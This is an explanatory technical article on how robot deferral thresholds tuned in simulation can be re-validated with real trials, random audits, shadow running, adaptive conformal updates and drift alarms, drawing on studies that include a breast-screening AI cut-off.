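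| Reweighted simulated cases | The same input has the same answer in both settings | Fails |
| Sets scaled by entropy | The model is less certain where it is wrong more often | Fails if the mugs look familiar |
| Worst-case threshold | Reality is within the simulated range | Works if the range includes a gripper this slippery |

Translation worked for the satellite because the correct answer doesn't depend on the lighting. It would be much less useful for predicting whether a grasp will hold. The worst-case threshold can still work when the physics changes because the team simulated that change beforehand, but it leads to extra questions whenever the change doesn't happen.

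Han and colleagues also found it hard to predict whether a label-free correction will work. They set a threshold on clip art and applied it to photographs of the same 65 kinds of object. It covered 98% of the photographs overall but only 19% in the worst class. Using a separate threshold for each class, still set on clip art, raised coverage in the worst class to 86%. The same change did almost nothing for a transfer between two sets of human-action recordings, where coverage stayed near 50% overall and near zero in the worst class. This difference could not have been predicted from the source thresholds alone.

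A robot's measurements can be as ambiguous as photographs. Abouagour and Min (2026), in *Audit Before You Commit*, studied a robot that taps a surface to locate a hole and then has one chance to insert a peg. If two equally likely hole positions produce the same measurements but need different aims, at least half of the insertions will fail, whatever confidence the robot requires before it commits. In their simulations, more taps made the robot more confident, but after eight random taps its set of possible positions excluded the true one in 17% of episodes. Conformal calibration restored the set's coverage, yet confidently wrong cases still passed the confidence check.

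The overconfidence came from a 2.1-millimetre error in the robot's model of what it would feel from a tap, which the simulator's ground truth exposed. Correcting the error cut failures from 35% to 11% on new simulated cases, and the same correction worked unchanged in a second physics engine. In a third engine, a different mismatch remained. A team with no real labels can therefore easily test a threshold by moving it to another simulator. If the threshold fails there, it is probably too fragile for a real robot, but a pass may only mean that both simulators contain the same error.

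## How many real trials does re-validation take?

Real trials can answer questions that unlabelled images can't. The number a team needs depends on whether it is checking an existing threshold or fitting a new one. To check a threshold, the team keeps it fixed, runs the robot and counts failures. To fit a new one, the team uses real-world scores to choose the cut-off. It then has to check the new threshold on different cases, because it chose the cut-off to suit the ones used for fitting.

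### Checking an old threshold

If unassisted actions fail with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5% this drops below 5% when n reaches 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048. So 59 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the team wants to tolerate a failure or two, it needs more trials:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
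|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A team that planned 59 trials and saw one failure can claim only that the failure rate is below 7.8%. With two failures, the bound rises to 10.3%.

These numbers count only unassisted actions, so a robot that asks for help on 40% of tasks needs about 98 tasks to produce 59 unassisted actions. Those 98 tasks are also enough to estimate the help rate to within about ten percentage points. The trials also have to be independent, so 59 attempts to pick up the same mug provide far less evidence than attempts on 59 different objects.

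Fifty-nine trials is the minimum, and it is often too few. A robot with a true failure rate of 2% is well within a 5% limit, but it would complete 59 trials without a failure only 30% of the time. Its chance of passing rises to 44% with 93 trials and one allowed failure, and to 55% with 124 trials and two. To raise it to about 80%, the team would need 234 trials with up to six failures allowed.

Extending the test from 59 trials to 93 after one failure, and to 124 after a second, gives a bad robot three chances to pass. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 5% would pass 9% of the time instead of 5%. The team should either fix the number of trials in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulator results with "anytime-valid" confidence intervals, which stay valid whenever the team decides to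 stop. The paper demonstrates the method on synthetic examples.

### Fitting a new threshold

Conformal calibration at α = 0.05 requires at least 19 real cases, because with 18 the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which does not exist.

Nineteen cases give 95% coverage on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but it draws only one. The actual coverage of a threshold fitted on n cases follows a Beta distribution:

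coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

To see why, replace each score by its percentile among all real scores. The percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is simply the percentile of whichever score became the threshold. With n = 49 and α = 0.1 that is the 45th smallest of 49 evenly distributed random numbers, which follows Beta(45, 5). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 90% target this works out as follows:

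| Real cases | Score used as threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage in the unluckiest 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points | Below 77% |
| 49 | 45th | 4.2 points | Below 82% |
| 400 | 361st | 1.5 points | Below 87% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | Below 88% |

Wang and colleagues recalibrated their diffraction system on 49 real structures. With so few, its true coverage could easily have been 86% or 94%, even if the data were exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

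A team with fewer cases can protect itself by calibrating for higher coverage than its target. Ren and colleagues chose KnowNo's threshold so that its coverage guarantee would hold with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set. With their 400 examples and a target of 85%, the Beta formula requires calibrating for about 89%. With 49 examples it would require 96%. The robot would then keep more options and ask more questions, which would take more of the operator's time. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that the average guarantee loses its relevance for small sets, and they propose one that describes the coverage of the single predictor a team has.

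The 59-trial rule applies here too, because if the threshold is the largest of n real scores, its coverage is at least 95% with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 62% for 19 cases and just over 95% for 59. The team has to use the largest score until it has 93 cases, when the second largest also gives 95% confidence. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), which traces the method to Wilks in 1941, notes that such jumps in the required number of cases often make the limit more extreme than necessary. The limit also depends heavily on one case. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) points out that half the time, a second sample of 59 has a larger maximum than the first.

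KnowNo's 400 examples, which were probably text only, took four hours to label, or an hour and a half for single-step tasks. If each case needed a three-minute physical rollout, including time to put the objects back, 400 cases would take 20 hours and 59 would take about three hours.

### Stretching a small real set

Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference, the method Bashari and colleagues designed for combining real and synthetic cases, has in effect three steps:

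1. Compute the usual conformal threshold from the synthetic scores.
2. Use the real scores to set a permitted range. The method works out where each real score would probably rank among the synthetic ones if both came from the same distribution, and this picks out two real scores as the ends of the range.
3. Keep the synthetic threshold if it falls inside the range, and otherwise move it to the nearer end.

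In their experiments with 15 real cases, 1,000 synthetic ones and a 90% coverage target, the threshold must fall between the 13th and 15th smallest real scores. A new real score is equally likely to take any of 16 ranks, so average coverage must be between 13/16 (81%) and 15/16 (94%), however bad the synthetic data are. With a 95% target, the threshold is at least the largest real score and has no upper limit.

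They tested the method on photographs of 30 kinds of object, with 15 real photographs and 1,000 AI-generated images for each kind. The table shows coverage and the average number of answers kept for cigarette lighters, whose generated images were realistic, and Siberian huskies, whose generated images were not.

| Object | Target | Real images only | Generated images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
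| Lighter | 95% | 100%, 30 answers | 95%, 3.9 | 97%, 5.8 |
| Husky | 95% | 100%, 30 answers | 57%, 2.3 | 94%, 4.2 |
| Lighter | 90% | 94%, 5.4 answers | 90%, 3.2 | 90%, 3.9 |
| Husky | 90% | 94%, 4.0 answers | 44%, 1.5 | 80%, 2.4 |

Adding the generated images helps a lot at the 95% target, because with only 15 real images the system has to keep all 30 answers. At the 90% target, ordinary calibration on the real images already works. Adding the generated images makes the sets smaller, but coverage for huskies falls ten points below the target. A safety case should therefore quote the guaranteed minimum coverage rather than the target.

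The number of real cases determines that floor. At a 98% target, the method kept every answer with 5 or 10 real images and gave useful sets with 15 or more, whereas ordinary calibration needs 49. But the guarantee with 15 is only 15/16, or 94%. A team that wants a guaranteed floor of 95% without keeping every answer needs 19 real cases, the same number as with ordinary calibration. Synthetic data can make the sets smaller and the threshold less dependent on luck, but it can't lower that minimum. The tests covered image recognition and medical spending, so how well the method works with a robot simulator is unknown.

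### Pairing real and simulated trials

Simulation can also help with checking. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe SureSim, which estimates a policy's average real-world performance from many simulated trials and a few real ones. The team recreates each real trial in the simulator, with the same object in the same place, and scores both. The average difference between the paired scores measures the simulator's bias:

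estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

In one experiment, a robot arm trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up other objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. The real score averaged 0.246 on 60 objects, while their simulated copies averaged 0.188, so the simulator underestimated the real score by 0.058. Another 700 simulated objects averaged 0.174, and adding the 0.058 correction gives an estimated real score of about 0.23. This correction removes any constant bias in the simulator, so the estimate's precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from one trial to the next.

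In this experiment, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores. The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone, which saved just over 25% of the hardware trials. The real data came from 300 rollouts, five for each of the 60 objects. With π0, a VLA model, the saving was just over 20% when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59.

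In a third test, π0 started only from easy positions, and pairing brought no benefit. Its average real score was 0.98, which left little variation for the simulator to predict, and the differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did. This is discouraging for checking deferral thresholds, because a threshold that works leaves few failures. Suppose a robot fails silently on 5% of tasks both in reality and in simulation. Pairing reduces the variance only if more than about half of the failures happen on the same tasks in both. If fewer do, pairing makes the estimate worse, even though the simulator's failure rate is exactly right.

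Other researchers are adopting the approach anyway. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for delicate manipulation, uses paired trials with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. Saving a fifth of its hardware trials is worthwhile for a team that has already built such a simulator, but it doesn't make 20 real trials as informative as 400.

### What the logs leave out

Once a robot is in service, its logs can serve as real trials for a team considering a higher threshold, because they contain the outcome of every action the robot would still take. But they can mislead a team that wants to lower the threshold. When the robot defers, a person acts instead, so nobody sees how the robot's action would have turned out. Statisticians call these missing outcomes censored.

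Take the earlier worked example with the order of the scores intact and the threshold at 0.9. Suppose an operator handles every deferred case and succeeds 99% of the time.

| Score | Who acted | Success rate in the log | Robot's own success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Operator | 99% | 60%, unseen |
| 0.80 | Operator | 99% | 75%, unseen |
| 0.90 | Robot | 90% | 90% |
| 0.95 | Robot | 95% | 95% |

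An analyst who forgot to separate the operator's cases from the robot's would conclude that the robot does best when it is least confident. A more careful analyst might use only the robot's cases and extend the trend downwards, predicting 80% success at a score of 0.8 and 70% at 0.7. Both predictions are too high, but the log has no data that could show this.

The log can be incomplete above the threshold too. If a robot puts a mug in the wrong cupboard and nobody notices, the log records a success, so somebody also has to inspect a random sample of the unassisted actions.

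### Random audits

The direct remedy is to let the robot act on a random share of the cases it would normally defer, with a person watching if possible. The number of audits depends on the precision the team wants. To estimate a failure rate p to within e either way, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

For a failure rate of around 10%, that gives:

| Margin | Audits needed |
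|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 |
| ±5 points | 139 |
| ±3 points | 385 |
| ±2 points | 865 |

These audits should cover deferrals whose scores the threshold change would affect. If the team is considering lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, auditing deferrals that score 0.3 won't help it decide; it needs audits of those between 0.7 and 0.8. With 50 deferrals a day in that range and a 10% audit rate, 139 audits take about four weeks.

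Often the team only has to decide whether the system should act or ask, which takes fewer audits than estimating the failure rate precisely. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a question, acting is better if the failure rate is below 10%. According to the first table in this section, 29 audits without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 10%.

The audited cases have to be chosen at random. If operators let the robot try whenever a task looks easy, the audited cases will fail less often than the rest. The audit rate can vary with the score as long as the log records the rate, because each outcome can then be weighted by one over its chance of selection. SureSim's estimator weights its randomly chosen real trials in the same way. But a very low rate makes the result unstable, because at 2% each audited failure stands for 50 failures.

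Audits carry a higher expected penalty when the robot fails more often on the deferred cases. At a 25% failure rate, each audit has an expected penalty of 2.5 instead of 1, so 139 audits add about 209 to the total penalty. That may be acceptable for a robot sorting laundry, but nobody should send a driverless car through a dark junction to test whether it needed to ask.

### Shadow running

When audits are too dangerous, the robot can choose an action and record it before the person answers, without carrying it out. Engineers call this shadow running. It gives a comparison for every deferred case and adds no physical risk. It suits systems such as KnowNo particularly well, because the person's choice among the options also shows whether the robot's preferred option was correct.

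But the comparison measures agreement with the operator, which can differ from success. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the robot is right 90% of the time, the operator is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 86% of cases, so the robot appears to be wrong 14% of the time when it is actually wrong 10% of the time. Disagreement overstates the error rate further if several actions are acceptable. Disagreement can also understate the error rate, because a correct plan may still end in a failed grasp, as in KnowNo's kitchen test.

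Shadow running also provides little evidence about later steps, because after the person acts, the task continues from the situation they created, and nobody learns where the robot's own choice would have led.

A small number of audits can correct these errors, just as real trials correct a simulator. The person answers first, and then the robot carries out its own choice anyway in a random share of cases. Suppose the robot disagrees with the operator on 14% of 2,000 deferred cases. Among 200 audited cases, it disagrees on 15% but fails on only 12%. Disagreement therefore overstates failure by three points, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 11%. Badithela and colleagues did not study deferral, but their arithmetic and its limitation both apply here. The audits save effort only if disagreement predicts failure well on individual cases.

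### When separate thresholds are worth the data

The conformal guarantee holds only on average, so a shared threshold can meet its target and still fail badly at one site. *A Gentle Introduction* gives an example in which the prediction sets always contain the truth for 90% of cases and never for the other 10%, so coverage is exactly 90%. The 10% could be one warehouse whose lighting differs from the rest.

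A separate threshold for each site fixes the problem, but each threshold needs its own data. For 20 sites at α = 0.05, the minimum is 380 real cases. If each site needs as many examples as KnowNo used (400), the total is 8,000.

A separate threshold is also noisier than a shared one. With 49 cases and a 90% target, chance alone typically moves a site's coverage by about four percentage points. If the shared threshold is within four points of the target at that site, replacing it may well move coverage further from the target. With 400 cases, a separate threshold becomes worthwhile once the shared one is off by more than about 1.5 points. The case for a separate threshold is stronger if the shared one gives too little coverage, since too much coverage only leads to extra questions.

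It therefore makes sense to check the shared threshold at each site first and fit a new one only where it fails the check. Checking for a failure rate below 10% takes 29 unassisted trials without a failure, or 580 across 20 sites. Still, if all 20 sites had a failure rate of exactly 10%, about one would pass by luck.

The same reasoning applies to tasks, except that a rare task may never produce 19 labelled cases. Until it does, the robot can ask every time, which adds few questions because the task is rare.

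Data from other sites may be better than simulated data for supplementing a small local set. In a similar test with their photographs, Bashari and colleagues kept 15 real images of each kind of object but replaced the generated images with 1,500 real photographs of 100 other kinds. At a 98% target, coverage for huskies was 99%, with an average of 6.3 answers, compared with 94% coverage when they used generated images. Using only the 20 other kinds with the most similar scores lowered the average to 5.2 answers and kept coverage at 99%. The guaranteed floor was 94% in all three cases because each used 15 real images of huskies.

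## How can a threshold be kept valid after deployment?

Real trials show only that a threshold works under the conditions tested. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, set conformal thresholds for a two-armed robot that handles data-centre cables. They warn that changes in the environment or operator behaviour, hardware wear, and sensor drift can each make the actual error rate differ from the rate such a threshold was set to give. A team can update the threshold automatically as outcomes arrive, or keep it fixed and watch for signs that it has stopped working.

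### Adjusting the threshold after every case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that changes the tolerated miss rate after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − error(t)).

α without a time index is the target, γ is the step size, and error(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers α(t), which raises the threshold and makes the next set larger. The table follows five cases with a 10% target, γ = 0.05 and 400 calibration scores.

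| Case | α(t) | Threshold | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 361st smallest score | Covered | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 359th | Missed | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 377th | Missed | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 395th | Missed | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | None, so every answer stays | Covered | −0.025 |

A robot that asks for help unless exactly one answer remains would now ask for help on seven cases in a row (cases 5 to 11), however easy they are, because α(t) rises by only 0.005 each time.

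Gibbs and Candès used a step of γ = 0.005, which keeps α(t) steadier but makes it react more slowly. If every real score were beyond the calibrated range, the system would miss 22 times in a row before it kept every answer, compared with three times at γ = 0.05. The best step depends on how fast conditions change, which a team rarely knows in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four newer methods that address this problem.

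The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT). With γ = 0.005 and a 10% target, this bound is about 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases. For the first 200 cases, the bound allows any miss rate from 0% to 100%.

The guaranteed miss rate is also only an average over time. Suppose again that every real score is beyond the calibrated range. The method then settles into a cycle in which it keeps every answer for nine cases and misses on the tenth. The miss rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but the robot would have been wrong every time it could have acted alone. Adding recent cases to the calibration scores breaks this cycle, and Gibbs and Candès did so in their tests.

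Those tests used predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate. For four companies, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within chance variation of 90%, while a fixed threshold failed badly, for example on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès picked these four from 12 because the fixed threshold clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

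### When nobody supplies the right answer

A share-price forecaster learns the true answer every day, but a robot usually learns the right action only when it asks for help. Updates would then come only from cases in which the robot already had doubts, and unreported failures would never raise the threshold.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, handle this with intermittent quantile tracking, which adjusts the threshold q directly. If someone supplies the right answer,

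q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ / p(t)) × (error(t) − α),

and otherwise q stays the same. Here p(t) is the probability that someone supplies the answer. With γ = 0.01 and a 10% target, a miss raises q by 0.009 when the robot asks, since p(t) is then 1. If a person checks a random fifth of unassisted actions, a miss among those raises q by 0.045 because, as in random audits, it stands for five.

The long-run error rate again approaches the target, but only on average over which answers people happen to supply. If by chance nobody answered during a run, the threshold would never move. The method also needs p(t) to be above zero and roughly known. If operators step in mainly when something looks wrong, the observed cases will contain too many errors and the robot will ask too often.

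ConformalDAgger, which Zhao and colleagues built on this method, puts an interval around each movement the robot plans. The interval should contain the movement a human expert would make. The robot asks for help when the interval gets too wide, and later retrains on the expert's corrections. The guarantee covers only the interval. Zhao and colleagues set the width threshold by hand so that the robot would rarely ask for help at first, and nothing limits the error rate of the actions it takes without help.

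ConformalDAgger was first tested on a simulated robot that had to carry a cup to a goal, with expert input on a random 20% of steps. Partway through, the expert switched to a different goal. In that episode, the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an older method that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's movement at most 40% of the time, and later about 20%. EnsembleDAgger's intervals missed it every time at first, and later about 40% of the time.

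Both methods asked for little help when the expert kept the same goal. ConformalDAgger did about as well as the older methods when the researchers changed the robot's starting position but not the goal. This is disappointing for transfer from simulation, where unfamiliar surroundings are a more typical problem than an expert with a new preference.

In a hardware test, a robot arm learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. When the expert kept wiping straight, the arm's uncertainty stayed below the cut-off in the episode that Zhao and colleagues show in detail. When the expert switched to zigzags, the arm requested about 35 time steps of help in total, well above EnsembleDAgger's figure, and it made clearer zigzags after retraining. Zhao and colleagues judged those zigzags by eye and gave no error rate for the unassisted movements. The 20% of expert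 input also came from random prompts, so the test didn't show what happens when operators decide for themselves when to step in.

### Holding the help rate instead

These methods aim for a fixed error rate and let the number of questions vary. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) comes from an older line of work that instead gives the robot a budget of human interventions. A simple budget rule ranks recent cases by confidence and sets the threshold so that the robot asks about, say, the least confident quarter.

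A fixed help rate makes staffing easy to plan. But if the robot gets worse at everything, the ranking of cases stays the same and so does the number of questions. In the first worked example, if the order of the cases didn't change, a 25% budget would let the error rate on unassisted actions rise from 5.7% to 13.3%. A team that fixes either the help rate or the error rate has to monitor the other.

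### Unclear instructions and tasks the robot can't do

Answering a robot's question doesn't help if the robot can't do the task anyway. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that tries to tell an unclear instruction from a task beyond the robot's ability:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten possible movements.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras will see, works out the result of each movement, and a vision-language model describes each result in words.
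3. Another vision-language model rates how well each description fits the instruction. "None of the above" is always one of the options.
4. A conformal threshold removes the unlikely options. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question such as "left or right?". If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls, and later learns from the correction.

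Unlike KnowNo's threshold, this one takes the robot's ability into account, because every option except "none of the above" is a movement that the policy produced. This works only if the predicted results and their descriptions are accurate, which Yuan and colleagues assume.

They calibrated the system for 85% coverage on 80 pairs, each with a starting scene and an instruction. They then tested a real robot arm on two tasks, putting a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. Each figure in the table is the share of tasks completed over 20 trials.

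| | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| With an uncalibrated checker | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| With calibration and questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Calibration and questions helped most with ambiguous instructions, as expected, but a 15-point gain is only three trials. The 85% target is for choosing the right response, which can be a justified request for help, so the robot may complete fewer than 85% of tasks.

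People had to provide input on 6% of steps in the cup task and 5% in the block task, compared with 16% and 26% under EnsembleDAgger. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, so these figures understate the burden on a customer who finds questions annoying. In a fleet, whether the robot needs an answer or a correction could also determine who gets the request. The customer knows which bin they meant, but correcting a movement takes a trained operator.

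### Alarms that a team can check every day

A team that runs an ordinary statistical test on its robot's error rate every day will probably get a false alarm eventually, because each test adds another chance of one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated data. A test set to a 10% false-alarm rate met that rate when they ran it once, but quickly exceeded it when they repeated it as data arrived.

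Their alternative compares an upper bound on the error rate during validation with a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. The lower bound is built to hold at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. Suppose the robot failed on 5% of validation tasks, the upper bound is 7%, and the team tolerates an increase of five percentage points. The alarm then goes off once the lower bound exceeds 12%. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, a value the team chooses, however long the robot runs.

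The tolerance lets a team ignore harmless changes. When Podkopaev and Ramdas added three strengths of fog to photographs, only the heaviest consistently reduced coverage enough to matter. The method needs true outcomes, though they may arrive late.

A failure rate averaged over the whole deployment rises slowly when performance worsens after a long good period. If the robot completes 1,000 tasks with a 5% failure rate and the rate then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 875 tasks to reach 12%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that avoids this problem by starting a new test at every case, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, on average after at least 1/δ cases.

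*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses imaginary bets to detect change. For each new labelled case, the method calculates the share of scores higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 minus the share. An unusually bad score with a share of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, and an ordinary one with a share of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Twelve consecutive cases at 0.02 would make the stake grow more than a hundredfold. If the alarm goes off when the stake has grown c-fold, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, or 1% for a hundredfold limit.

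The method first reweights the calibration cases to adapt to a change in the inputs, and it raises an alarm only if the new scores still don't fit. A second set of bets, based on the inputs alone, helps identify the cause. If the winnings from both sets grow, the inputs have become too unfamiliar for reweighting. If only the main set's winnings grow, the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, as they would if a robot's gripper became slippery.

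Over 200 runs, Prinster and colleagues measured the average number of labelled cases that arrived between a harmful change and the alarm, with a 1% limit on false alarms.

| Data | Prinster and colleagues | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Most of this gap disappeared with the versions of both methods designed to restart, with a false alarm about once every 20,000 cases. The delays were 102 to 156 cases for Prinster and colleagues' method and 111 to 193 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's. How the alarm handles old data seems to matter more than which of the two methods a team picks.

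If audits provide five labelled cases a day, a delay of 116 to 190 cases is about 23 to 38 days. More harmful changes take less time to detect, as Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) showed in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*. A team can also shorten the delay by adding labels guessed by another model. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined one true label per time step with 15 guessed ones and used the true labels to correct the guesses, much as SureSim corrects a simulator. On noisy photographs, this cut the delay from about 200 time steps to 160. An alarm that used no true labels never went off during the test. These figures allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

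The betting method also assumes that a new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The corrected version of the *WATCH* paper states this assumption, which the first versions left out. Robot data may violate it, and consecutive camera frames clearly do. The assumption is more plausible when each run is scored once, as Ward and colleagues do by taking the run's highest smoothed score.

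### A cut-off that failed in breast screening

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested how a fixed cut-off transfers from one real setting to another, with no simulator involved. They studied a Google system that scores mammograms and recommends recalling a woman for further tests if the score is high enough. They set the cut-off on images from 2016, then ran the system in 2023 at 12 London sites, where it had no influence on anyone's care.

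| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original cut-off | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new cut-off | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI recalled far too many women, so the researchers changed the cut-off after about two weeks. It still ranked cases about as well as before, since a breast with cancer had about a 98% chance of scoring higher than one without in both the old and the new data. As in the worked example where the order stayed intact, the scores were still useful but the cut-off was wrong.

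The researchers chose the new cut-off based mainly on the recall rate. Only 73 of the 9,266 women in the whole study had a cancer that screening detected, so two weeks of data could reveal little about missed cancers. Resetting a cut-off to reach a target recall rate is a budget rule, which controls the workload but doesn't show whether the error rate has changed.

Newer scanners may explain part of the shift. In the older data, a newer model from one manufacturer led to a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 UK machines and found that image-processing software and settings vary between machines and over time, though it did not measure the effect on AI. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared a general threshold with device-specific ones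 for three devices in a Swiss screening programme and found that AI performance differed considerably between devices.

### What should trigger a new validation

Some changes are known in advance, so a team doesn't have to wait for an alarm.

| Change | Evidence that it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New policy or model version | In simulation, BOKBO's safety limit held in 42% of splits after a change of model, down from 86% | Fit a new threshold |
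| New sensor or image software | Recall rates of 10.9% and 6.3% on two scanners from one manufacturer | Check the old threshold, and refit if it fails |
| New site | A shared threshold can meet its target on average and fail at one site | Check the old threshold there |
| New operators or working methods | ConformalDAgger's intervals missed far more often when the expert changed goals | Measure how accurate and fast the answers are, and check what counts as a correct action |
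| Wear and gradual drift | Ward and colleagues name both as risks but did not measure them | Rely on an alarm, since no single date marks the change |

A new model version needs a new threshold even if the model has improved, because the same score may now mean something different. Yuan and colleagues recalibrated for this reason after their robot had learned from corrections. Supplier updates are easier to miss, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that commercial mammography systems receive them regularly.

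### A procedure for deployment

The methods can be combined in the following order, although nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on a robot whose threshold was tuned in simulation.

| Step | What the team does | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Records the system's choices while people make every decision | Breast screening, where it exposed the bad cut-off before it could affect patients |
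| 2. Conservative start | Lets the robot act alone only on its most confident cases | Untested as a way to introduce a simulated threshold |
| 3. Random audits | Checks a random share of unassisted actions and, where safe, of deferred cases | Partly, through the random expert input on one robot arm |
| 4. Updates | Moves the threshold as outcomes arrive | Recorded data, and the same robot arm |
| 5. Alarm | Tests the audited outcomes continuously, and tracks the help rate and waiting times | Recorded and simulated data |
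| 6. Rollback | Returns to the last policy and threshold that passed validation together | Untested |

In step 4, it is probably safer to let software raise the threshold automatically but require new audits before anyone lowers it, although the robot will then ask more questions. Adaptive conformal inference lowers the threshold after any run of covered cases, even if it covered them only by keeping every answer. Cases 5 to 11 in the example above count as successes, but they are not evidence that the robot has improved.

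Rollback has to restore the policy and the threshold together, because the old threshold applies only to the old policy's scores. Rollback also works only for changes the team made itself. If the gripper has worn out or the building has new lighting, the old pair will fail too, and the remaining option is for the robots to ask about every decision. Few fleets could do that with all their robots running. In the earlier hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, the operators could support only 28 robots asking this often.
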